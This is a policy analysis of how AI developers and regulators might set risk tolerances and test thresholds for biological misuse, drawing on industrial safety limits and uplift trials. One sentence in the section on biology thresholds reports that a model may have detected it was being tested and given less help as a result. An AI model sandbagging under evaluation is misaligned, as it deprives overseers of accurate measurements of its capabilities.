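The rule assumes the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the 20-to-1 ratio falls to 10 to 1 and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%. A response with greater downsides also has a higher cut-off, so evidence that justifies filtering dangerous requests may not justify cancelling the release.

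This arithmetic helps explain what companies mean when they say they "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous. The phrase is literally true of almost any capable model, because no test can bring *p* down to zero. A company therefore has to decide how small a probability it will accept, and that decision reflects how much harm it thinks a miss would cause. This makes precautionary activation a choice about risk tolerance, even when a company presents it as a scientific finding.

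Requiring proof of danger before adding safeguards is also a choice about risk tolerance. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High threshold, which concerns help for novices making known biological or chemical threats, but it treated the model as High anyway. Waiting until it was 90% sure would have meant treating needless safeguards as nine times as bad as failing to safeguard a model that had reached the threshold. That would be hard to defend when such a failure could contribute to a pandemic. The same reasoning supports Epoch AI's favourable view of Anthropic's precautions with Claude Opus 4.

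The weakness of "cannot rule out" is that outsiders cannot tell what probability it stands for. One company might use the phrase when it thinks *p* is 2% and another when it thinks *p* is 40%. This matters more if such uncertainty is common. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic expects developers may spend significant time in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests do not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

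Some of that ambiguity comes from the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic said its CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, was so loosely specified that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model had passed it. Better tests cannot resolve that kind of doubt, because the developer has not said exactly where the threshold is.

### Why companies keep moving to harder tests

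Failing an easy test is reassuring, but passing one does little to prove that a model is dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) imagines the head of an AI company whose model does well on a test of biological knowledge. Critics reply that knowing facts is different from getting an experiment to work, so the company adds a test of laboratory troubleshooting. When a later model passes that, critics reply that a novice would not know what to ask. If a trial then shows that novices do benefit, critics can say that most terrorists lack a proper laboratory, or that they would still fail to obtain the materials or plan the attack.

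Each objection is reasonable, but a company that answers each with a harder test may never get a result that everyone accepts as a reason to act. Righetti warned that as soon as 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. Something close to this has happened with written tests.

Some invented numbers show why an easy test is lopsided. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being over the line. The table gives the revised probability after a pass or a fail on three tests.

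| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | *p* after a pass | *p* after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Easy, but poorly run | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

Passing the easy test barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous, because most harmless models pass too. Failing it cuts that probability to well under 1%. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence of danger, but failing it is less reassuring than failing a well-run easy test, because many dangerous models would also fail the hard one. Companies that replace easy tests with hard ones therefore get better evidence of danger but weaker evidence of safety.

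The "poorly run" row reflects an objection from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which argues that a test shows only the least a model can do, because better prompting, extra training or additional tools might bring out abilities that the testers missed. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In the invented example, if a dangerous model fails the easy test one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, *p* after a fail stays above the 5% cut-off.

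Despite this objection, a model's failure on a test of dangerous abilities can still give some reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, developers need only find the abilities that attackers could bring out, and that evaluators can probably do this better than amateurs. Evaluators have less of an advantage over a government, and almost none if anyone can download the model and modify it. The model's failure is therefore fairly good evidence about what novices could do with it on the developer's servers, but much weaker evidence about what people could do with a downloadable model.

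Righetti proposed that developers and decision-makers agree in advance on tests hard and realistic enough to justify action. He suggested a trial in which non-experts would each get $50,000, about three months and a garage-style laboratory to try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors, and the rest would have only the internet. The 2025 Active Site trial was a partial step in this direction.

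Even the full version of Righetti's trial would not settle policy, as he recognised. He asked whether a 5% success rate would be enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. An earlier OpenAI study using written tasks treated an expert's mark of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, a threshold its researchers acknowledged was fairly arbitrary. If participants in both halves of Righetti's trial often succeeded, the danger would be serious but the model would have added little to it, so restricting the model might not help much.

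### Do companies say how much risk they accept?

Most companies have published little that would connect a test result to an acceptable level of risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest standard), and gave less credit for wording such as "may consider" than for a firm commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

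Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results were especially low on the points that connect evidence to decisions:

| What the researchers looked for | Scores among the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| A stated risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | None above 10% |
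| Numerical thresholds for key risk indicators | Eight companies at 10% or below |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| A case that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within the tolerance | None above 50% |

Several companies described how severe the harms they wanted to prevent would be, but not what probability of those harms would be acceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company cannot use these figures alone to decide whether a 0.01% chance of such a disaster is too high.

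Key risk indicators (measurable stand-ins for risk, such as test scores) were also vague. Someone who knew a model's exact virology score could not tell from a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" whether the company should act. Numerical thresholds are possible in at least some areas. For AI systems that speed up AI research, OpenAI set the threshold at completing a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company gave a comparable figure for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

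The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices but a vague document would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The standards are also demanding. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 39% in the area covering risk tolerances and thresholds, compared with 75% in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt existing governance methods, while some methods for setting AI risk tolerances may not exist yet.

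The assessment is also out of date for Anthropic, because it scored a May 2025 version of the company's policy and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. But the newer policy did not clearly tighten the link between tests and decisions. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 no longer specified in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a biological threshold. It called instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This lets Anthropic consider more kinds of evidence and drop tests that have become too easy, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to predict or check.

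### Should companies fix their limits in advance?

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit beforehand guards against motivated reasoning by companies that want to release a model. It also ties the result to a decision, so the company cannot publish an alarming estimate and carry on. They add that a limit on risk, unlike a list of required safeguards, leaves companies free to find cheaper or more effective protections.

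Written limits also make it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason, but nobody could have noticed the change if the draft had contained no numbers. The episode also shows that a voluntary limit does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it.

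The main argument against fixing a limit is that it would be falsely precise, because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain. A limit of ten expected deaths a year would be little help to the two officials above, whose first estimates were one and 1,000. Koessler and colleagues reply that, until estimates improve, a limit should inform the decision without dictating it. Exceeding it could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to bring in outside evaluators for further tests. This is a sensible response to unreliable estimates, but it removes some of the protection against motivated reasoning, because a company that treats the limit as one consideration among several can still find reasons to exceed it.

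A fixed limit may also encourage companies to produce low estimates. If a high estimate would block a release, lowering the estimate may be easier than lowering the risk, especially when the estimate is so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use more diverse and external assessors. Companies could also give each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one person controls the final figure. Outside checks are more important than dividing the work, though, because dividing it does not help if all the assessors underestimate the risk. If five assessors each lower their probability by a fifth, the product falls by about two-thirds (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

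Another objection is that general-purpose AI has too many uses for a developer to foresee or take responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept this and propose limiting the scope to cases where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. Biological misuse often meets both conditions.

A company that keeps to a strict limit may also fall behind rivals that have none. Some companies have responded by measuring their models' risk relative to that of other available models, or by reserving the right to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others.

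These objections are stronger for some parts of a decision than for others. Tests go out of date quickly, so a limit tied to a particular score may soon become meaningless. The acceptable level of risk, the standard of proof and the required response need not change with each new model. A company could fix those three in advance, keep the choice of tests open, and publish its reasons whenever it changed any of them.

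## How much risk is tolerable, and who should decide?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have stated tolerable risk in numbers for decades. Their numbers don't apply well to AI and biological weapons, but the reasoning behind them shows what anyone setting a tolerance has to decide. Officials who oversee dangerous pathogen research instead name the kinds of experiment that worry them and weigh the benefits case by case. Both approaches require value judgements on behalf of the people who will bear the risk, and for AI, companies have made most of them so far.

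### How other industries state a limit

Koessler and colleagues cite examples of risk thresholds from aviation and the UK nuclear industry. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000.

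The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also uses two limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 guide to its own decisions. It rules out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Between the limits, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

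HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, puts figures on that test. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentions a suggested multiplier of up to ten as the risk approaches the upper limit. An operator near that limit might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million for each death prevented, compared with about £1.65 million for an operator just above the lower limit.

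An AI developer under the same duty would have to keep adding safeguards, even after it had met its limit, until the next one cost far more than the harm it was likely to prevent. Capability thresholds usually require less, because a company has complied with its policy once it has applied the safeguards attached to a threshold.

The upper limit rests on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits to other people. Below that limit, decisions depend mostly on weighing costs and benefits. HSE thinks this would be inadequate on its own because it puts no ceiling on risk, and society regards some consequences as too extreme "however small the likelihood". The basic argument for a red line is the same.

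In practice, regulators seldom decide cases by these limits alone. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which is within the range HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took action against landlords who endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. The government also began licensing adventure centres after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historical death rate was low. A single AI-assisted attack could similarly lead a government to abandon a carefully calculated tolerance.

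### Scaling up from a chemical site

The nuclear limits apply to the risk to one person, so they are far too loose for a danger that reaches everyone on Earth. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of 8 billion people comes to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A limit for pandemics also has to account for how many people could die at once.

For large accidents, regulators use an FN-curve, a graph that plots the number of deaths, *N*, against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. They can draw a limit on the same graph and treat anything above it as intolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has set one point on such a limit, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

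That figure came from politics as well as engineering. Parliament discussed reports on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on that judgement, so the figure reflects what one government would accept for one community.

To extend the line to larger accidents, HSE's guidance for inspectors assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An attack that kills 100,000 people is 2,000 times as deadly as an accident that kills 50, so the limit becomes 2,000 times stricter:

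1/5,000 × 50/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 a year.

This limit would have settled the disagreement between the two hypothetical officials, whose estimates of the added harm differed a thousandfold. The first official estimates that the model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 for that many deaths. The second estimates that it adds a 1-in-100 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000, which is 100,000 times the limit for that many deaths. Both officials would have to refuse the release. A limit can settle a decision even when estimates differ enormously, as long as they all fall on the same side of it.

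The criterion still fits AI badly. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may be wrong even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. According to the inspectors' guidance, HSE also did not force operators to reduce risks on these grounds alone.

One problem is that attackers adapt, unlike mechanical parts such as valves. Someone refused by one model may reword the request, switch to another model or try a different method. The risk from a model therefore depends partly on the safeguards of other models, and it can change after release.

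A frequency of 1 in 10 million also can't be estimated from accident records, because there are none. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a developer would have to stay well below the level society considers intolerable.

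Finally, a limit that looks strict for one model may be lax for the industry as a whole. A chemical site mostly endangers its neighbours, whereas every model that could help someone start a pandemic endangers the same world population. If twenty models each just met the limit and their risks added up, their combined risk would be 1 in 500,000 a year.

### Pathogen research and the use of named categories

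US oversight of high-risk pathogen research has long relied on named categories of experiment. The current *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (US Government, 2026) dates from 20 July 2026 and replaces a 2024 policy. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven named ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of them appeared in a 2004 study known as the Fink Report.

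If a project might produce one of these outcomes, officials judge it individually. The lead researcher and a review committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the banned category. An independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The policy sets no numerical tolerance. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

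The ban is worded as a red line, since the policy's opening says that some research should not take place "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harms. Two reviewers who agreed on every scientific fact could therefore still disagree about whether a vaccine project crosses the line.

The ban also applies only where there is federal funding. The policy "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The system is not fully running yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much US medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it had set its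 own requirements. The deadline for agencies to publish guidance is mid-November 2026, 120 days after the policy's release.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences is permissive towards AI. Researchers may design new biological agents on a computer unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern, and the main restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy refers to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

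Many virologists would probably support that choice. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) analysed interviews with 20 researchers, nearly all of them academic virologists, and found that almost none wanted a fixed list of banned computational experiments. Some argued that the meaningful risk comes from laboratory work, which existing rules already cover. Others thought certain computational work should take place only in a controlled setting with restricted access. The interviews are a weak guide to what virologists think now, because they date from mid-2024, before most of the stronger test results, and fewer than a third of the people contacted took part.

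Named categories have an advantage over numerical limits for AI because a government can forbid something without estimating its probability. Case-by-case review is harder to carry over to AI. A review board sees one project with known researchers, facilities and aims, whereas a company releasing a model cannot know what millions of people will do with it. Walsh and Gronvall observe that existing oversight governs how people apply a technology, but not who may develop or distribute it. Case-by-case review would therefore work better for laboratories seeking access to a less restricted model than for a public release.

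### The choices inside a tolerance

A tolerance can limit the total risk of an attack or only the risk that a model adds. The public faces the total, but much of it comes from sources that no AI company controls. Limiting added risk is fairer to each company, but small increases can build up if each release is compared with the risk just before it. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of an attack by 10%, no single release looks alarming, yet the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high as at the start (1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6). A fixed baseline would avoid this, though each company would then have to answer for increases that its rivals caused.

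The limit also needs a unit. Aviation sets its limit per flight-hour, so the number of failures allowed grows with traffic. At 100 million flight-hours a year, a limit of one failure per billion flight-hours allows one failure every ten years. At 200 million, it allows one every five. If the limit for AI applied to each model, the total risk allowed would likewise grow as companies released more models.

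An industry-wide limit would not loosen, but someone would have to divide it among the models, and no company could manage it alone. If society tolerated a total risk of 1 in 10 million a year from twenty models, an equal split would give each of them 1 in 200 million. But equal shares make little sense if several models would serve an attacker equally well, because withdrawing any one of them would barely change the risk.

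A further choice is whether to count expected deaths or give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Proportional scaling treats an attack that kills 100,000 people as exactly as bad as 2,000 accidents that kill 50 people each. A regulator who thinks the single disaster is worse can use a steeper line, such as one on which the tolerable frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. Starting from HSE's figure for 50 deaths, the two lines give very different limits:

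| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, in proportion to deaths | Yearly limit, by the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |

After research questioned giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents, HSE's guidance for inspectors moved away from it and towards using expected deaths. Extra weight can direct money towards preventing one large disaster when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. But the case for it is stronger for pandemics than for factory accidents. A pandemic can fill hospitals and so kill people who never caught the disease, and a bad enough one could do permanent damage to a society.

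Medical benefits are the hardest part to count. A model might save lives by speeding up vaccine research. If safeguards would block dangerous requests and leave most research alone, the risk of releasing the model without them should be weighed only against the benefit of the research they would obstruct. The full benefit matters only when the alternative is not to release the model at all.

How much risk is tolerable also depends on who benefits and who bears the risk. HSE's upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". Nearly everyone in danger from an engineered pandemic would likewise have the risk imposed on them by others. Many live in countries that may be slow to receive the medicines meant to justify the risk, which is a reason to give those medicines less weight.

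### Who should decide?

AI companies have a reasonable claim to set the limit themselves, because they know their models best and can revise a limit quickly after an unexpected test result. But they profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, because society has not agreed on a tolerance for AI, developers can use the language of established safety standards while following limits that nobody can verify. Companies could at least disclose their limits. Stelling and colleagues advise one developer to publish the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, and to keep that figure separate from its test thresholds.

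Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit. A regulator has no product to sell, can compare confidential evidence from several companies, and can apply one limit to the whole industry. It can also publish numbers without applying them mechanically, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive does by describing its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. The main difficulty is expertise, because a regulator that depends on companies for its estimates may also adopt their judgement of the risk.

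The strongest argument for letting legislatures decide how much risk is acceptable is that the decision depends on values. Technical expertise cannot determine how many expected deaths a faster vaccine is worth, and voters can remove legislators whose answer they reject. The Canvey Island decision is a precedent, and some AI statutes already name levels of harm. Legislatures change laws slowly, though, so they are better suited to setting the level of acceptable risk than to choosing the tests that measure it.

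Pathogens cross borders, so a country that tolerates a high risk imposes it on everyone else. An international body could deal with this problem, which no national parliament can solve. Countries could in principle agree on numerical limits, since HSE's upper limits on risk to individuals reflect international agreements. But the virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed often saw a single worldwide policy on research as unachievable, and thought countries were more likely to agree on which research needs a policy at all. Ministers at the Seoul summit reached roughly that second kind of agreement on AI.

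The public has the most direct claim to decide, because it would bear the risk. Expertise helps people estimate a risk but gives them no special right to accept it for others. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, held that analysts had to take account of public attitudes and values. But in a document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, HSE recalled that many had thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and that some expected public discussion only to provoke objections. HSE published its account anyway, reasoning that many people were already worried and ought to have accurate information.

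These claims are compatible if each body makes the part of the decision it is suited to make. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk after public consultation, a regulator could divide that risk among companies and check their estimates, and the companies could choose the tests and safeguards. Raman and colleagues similarly want several groups to deliberate over thresholds, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. Until governments act, companies will keep choosing the level of risk by default, which makes it more important that they state the level they choose.

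### How much AI risk would the public accept?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Respondents could agree with that without giving anything up, so the questions that posed a trade-off are more informative. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years.

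The answers depend heavily on how the question frames the risk. If the other half would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe on those terms, then at least 44% of respondents would accept that risk and also wanted AI to be as safe as flying. They may have been thinking of everyday AI products when they asked for that level of safety, and of extraordinary benefits when they accepted the risk. Either way, a government could not derive a numerical risk tolerance from these results.

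The multiple of 4,000 in Noetel's title is less reliable than the survey. He compares a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight with expert forecasts of a 2% to 12% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The multiple therefore depends on how one converts between a risk per flight and a risk over decades.

The survey gives clearer evidence about who should decide. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much. The Minderoo Foundation (2026), an Australian philanthropic organisation, found that 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones when those were the only options, but this forced choice hides how many people would prefer something in between. Neither result shows how much risk Australians would accept from biological misuse in particular. To learn that, researchers would have to tell respondents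 the probability of an attack, the likely number of deaths and the research they would lose under a stricter limit.

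## How is a tolerated level of risk turned into a test threshold?

A company or regulator can turn a risk tolerance into a test threshold by working backwards from the harm it will accept. It calculates how much help a model could give attackers before the harm exceeds that level, then finds the test score that corresponds to that much help. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach for AI. They found it uncommon in other industries, although US nuclear regulators use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

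For biological misuse, the procedure has seven steps:

1. State the tolerance, for example as a maximum number of added deaths a year.
2. Choose the scenarios to cover: who attacks, with what kind of agent, and against whom.
3. Estimate the expected harm in each scenario without the model. This is the baseline.
4. Choose the key risk indicators that will stand in for parts of the risk model.
5. Estimate the uplift that a model with a given score provides.
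6. Add up the extra harm across the scenarios.
7. Find the score at which the total exceeds the tolerance. That score is the threshold.

The arithmetic is easy. The baseline and the uplift are hard, because biological attacks are too rare to supply much data on either.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator applies the expected-harm formula, *N* × *P* × *H*, to a single scenario with two attempts a year (*N*), a 1-in-1,000 chance that each succeeds (*P*), and 100,000 deaths from a success (*H*). (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The baseline is

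2 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 200 expected deaths a year.

This is an average over a very long time. In nearly every year, nobody would die, but about once in 500 years an attack would kill 100,000 people.

The regulator will tolerate 50 added deaths a year. If the model changes only the probability of success, the expected total may rise from 200 to 250, so the largest tolerable uplift is 250/200, or 1.25. Now suppose that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people instead. The baseline falls to 20, the total may rise to 70, and the tolerable uplift is 3.5. In general,

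largest tolerable uplift = 1 + (tolerated added harm ÷ baseline harm).

The limit is stricter when the baseline is worse, because the same ratio then adds more deaths. Doubling adds 200 deaths a year in the first version of the example and 20 in the second. A company that commits only to a ratio, such as "no more than double", has therefore not fixed how much harm it accepts.

Small gains at several stages can also compound. If an attack has four stages and the model makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the overall uplift is 1.4<sup>4</sup>, or about 3.8, which exceeds both limits. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold average effect across the tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial, though their data were also compatible with no effect.

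| | 100,000 deaths per success | 10,000 deaths per success |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, expected deaths a year | 200 | 20 |
| Largest tolerable uplift overall | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Largest tolerable uplift at each of four stages | about 1.06 | about 1.37 |
| Deaths a year added by an uplift of 1.4 at each stage | 568 | 57 |
| Share of the added harm that safeguards must prevent | 91% | 12% |

The last row comes from running the calculation in reverse. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk model can be used to find the safeguards that would keep risk within the tolerance, as well as the abilities that would push risk above it. In this example, the assumed death toll alone determines whether a model that helps equally at every stage needs very strong safeguards or very weak ones.

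The regulator still has to find the matching test score. Suppose three models scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a troubleshooting test, and trials found overall uplifts of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. If uplift rises steadily between those points, it reaches 1.25 at a score of about 42%, which becomes the threshold. None of the three models comes near an uplift of 3.5, so for the lower death toll the regulator would have to extrapolate or wait for trials of stronger models.

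Trials can also be too small to detect an uplift at the limit. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks with only the internet. From that baseline, the standard sample-size formula gives about 4,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.25-fold uplift. Detecting a 3.5-fold uplift would take about 70 per group, slightly fewer than Active Site had. A strict tolerance can therefore lead to a threshold so low that no affordable trial could show a model had crossed it. The regulator would then have to rely on cheaper proxies or require safeguards before anyone has measured an uplift.

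### When stages multiply

Multiplying the success probabilities of the stages is correct when an attacker must complete all of them and each probability assumes success at the earlier ones. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten is skilled and has a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 5% chance at each. The average success rate at each stage is 13.5%, so a researcher who measured the stages on separate groups and multiplied the results would get 1.8%. The true figure is about 8.3%, because most people who pass the first stage are skilled and will probably pass the second.

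Some stages offer alternative routes. If an attacker can try three independent routes and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%.

An assessor who considered only one route would estimate a 10% chance of success and greatly overestimate the stage as a barrier. Closing one of the three routes would lower the chance only to 19%. A model that raised the chance of success on one route from 10% to 50% would raise the chance for the whole stage to about 60%, even if it gave no help with the other two. A test that covers one route and finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence that the stage will stop an attacker. The formula assumes that the attacker has the time and money to try every route, and that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. An attacker whose lack of skill would make all three routes fail gains much less from having a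 choice.

Help at an early stage also raises the overall risk, even if a later stage is difficult. Suppose the chances of success at four stages are 50%, 50%, 20% and 2%, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. A model that made success at the first stage certain would double the overall chance, even though 49 out of 50 attackers who reached the last stage would still fail there. With 100,000 deaths per success, that adds 200 expected deaths a year, four times the tolerance in the example above. The hardest stages matter most because they leave the most room for improvement. Help at the first stage can at most double the overall chance, whereas help at the last stage could in principle multiply it by fifty.

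### Why biology has no common threshold yet

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive thresholds that every major developer could share. They wanted a common minimum trigger for stronger safeguards and an agreed way to measure it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. Companies now rely mostly on their own tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their thresholds.

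Anterola and colleagues used a six-step method developed at SaferAI, which corresponds to steps 2 to 7 above. It worked best for cyberattacks, where researchers have built a simulated corporate network that an AI agent must break into and take over in 32 steps. No model released before 2026 completed all 32, but GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The paper's lowest cyber floor takes effect once the rate at which a model completes all 32 steps is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed amount of computation and a fixed number of attempts.

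The biology scenario is a novice with basic scientific training using a known agent against civilians. It was chosen because the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe something similar. The scenario divides an attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. The main barrier to ideation is information. Enhancement and formulation depend mostly on tacit knowledge, and acquisition and delivery mostly on physical resources. Acquisition and delivery are treated as having alternative routes, which makes those barriers weaker than a simple product of probabilities suggests.

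The method was difficult to apply to biology because the baseline could not be checked against outcomes. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare an estimate with records of breaches and known software flaws. Biology has no comparable records, so experts can only estimate the chance of success at each stage.

Anterola and colleagues then looked for a key risk indicator that met three criteria: it still separates strong models from weaker ones, more than one organisation has validated it, and it is relevant to real attacks. They reviewed seven candidates:

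| Indicator | Does it still separate models? | Who has used it? | What does it cover? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Yes: best models about 52%, experts about 22% | Several organisations | Tacit knowledge for enhancement | Main indicator of tacit knowledge |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | No | OpenAI, with a biosecurity consultancy | Ideation | Excluded |
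| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Nearly saturated | OpenAI | Troubleshooting of written protocols | Secondary |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | OpenAI | Tacit knowledge for enhancement and formulation | Secondary, until other companies adopt it |
| Predicting and designing what biological sequences do | Yes | Anthropic | Enhancement | Emerging, mainly relevant to novel weapons |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | Not applicable | Anthropic | Nearly the whole process | Most relevant, but not standardised |
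| Tests of agents using biological tools | Unknown | OpenAI | Acquisition | Promising, but the method is unpublished |

No candidate test for biological misuse does what the simulated network does for cyberattacks. The VCT comes closest to meeting the first two criteria, but it covers only part of one stage. Anthropic's trials cover nearly all the stages, but nobody outside the company can repeat the trials. None of the benchmarks measures help with delivery, which is among the stages with the most serious consequences.

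The uplift estimates were just as uneven. Models had reached the top of the ideation tests and were still improving on the enhancement tests, but the gains across the whole process were small and did not rise steadily. In Anthropic's trials, uplift rose from 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the company's preset signal of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help as a result.

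Unable to set a biological floor, Anterola and colleagues specified what one would need:

- Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage and say how uncertain they were.
- A computer would draw values at random from those ranges many times and multiply them through the stages, which shows how uncertain the overall uplift is.
- The floor would take effect if the overall uplift exceeded a limit fixed in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations.
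- The uplift would have to be concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery.
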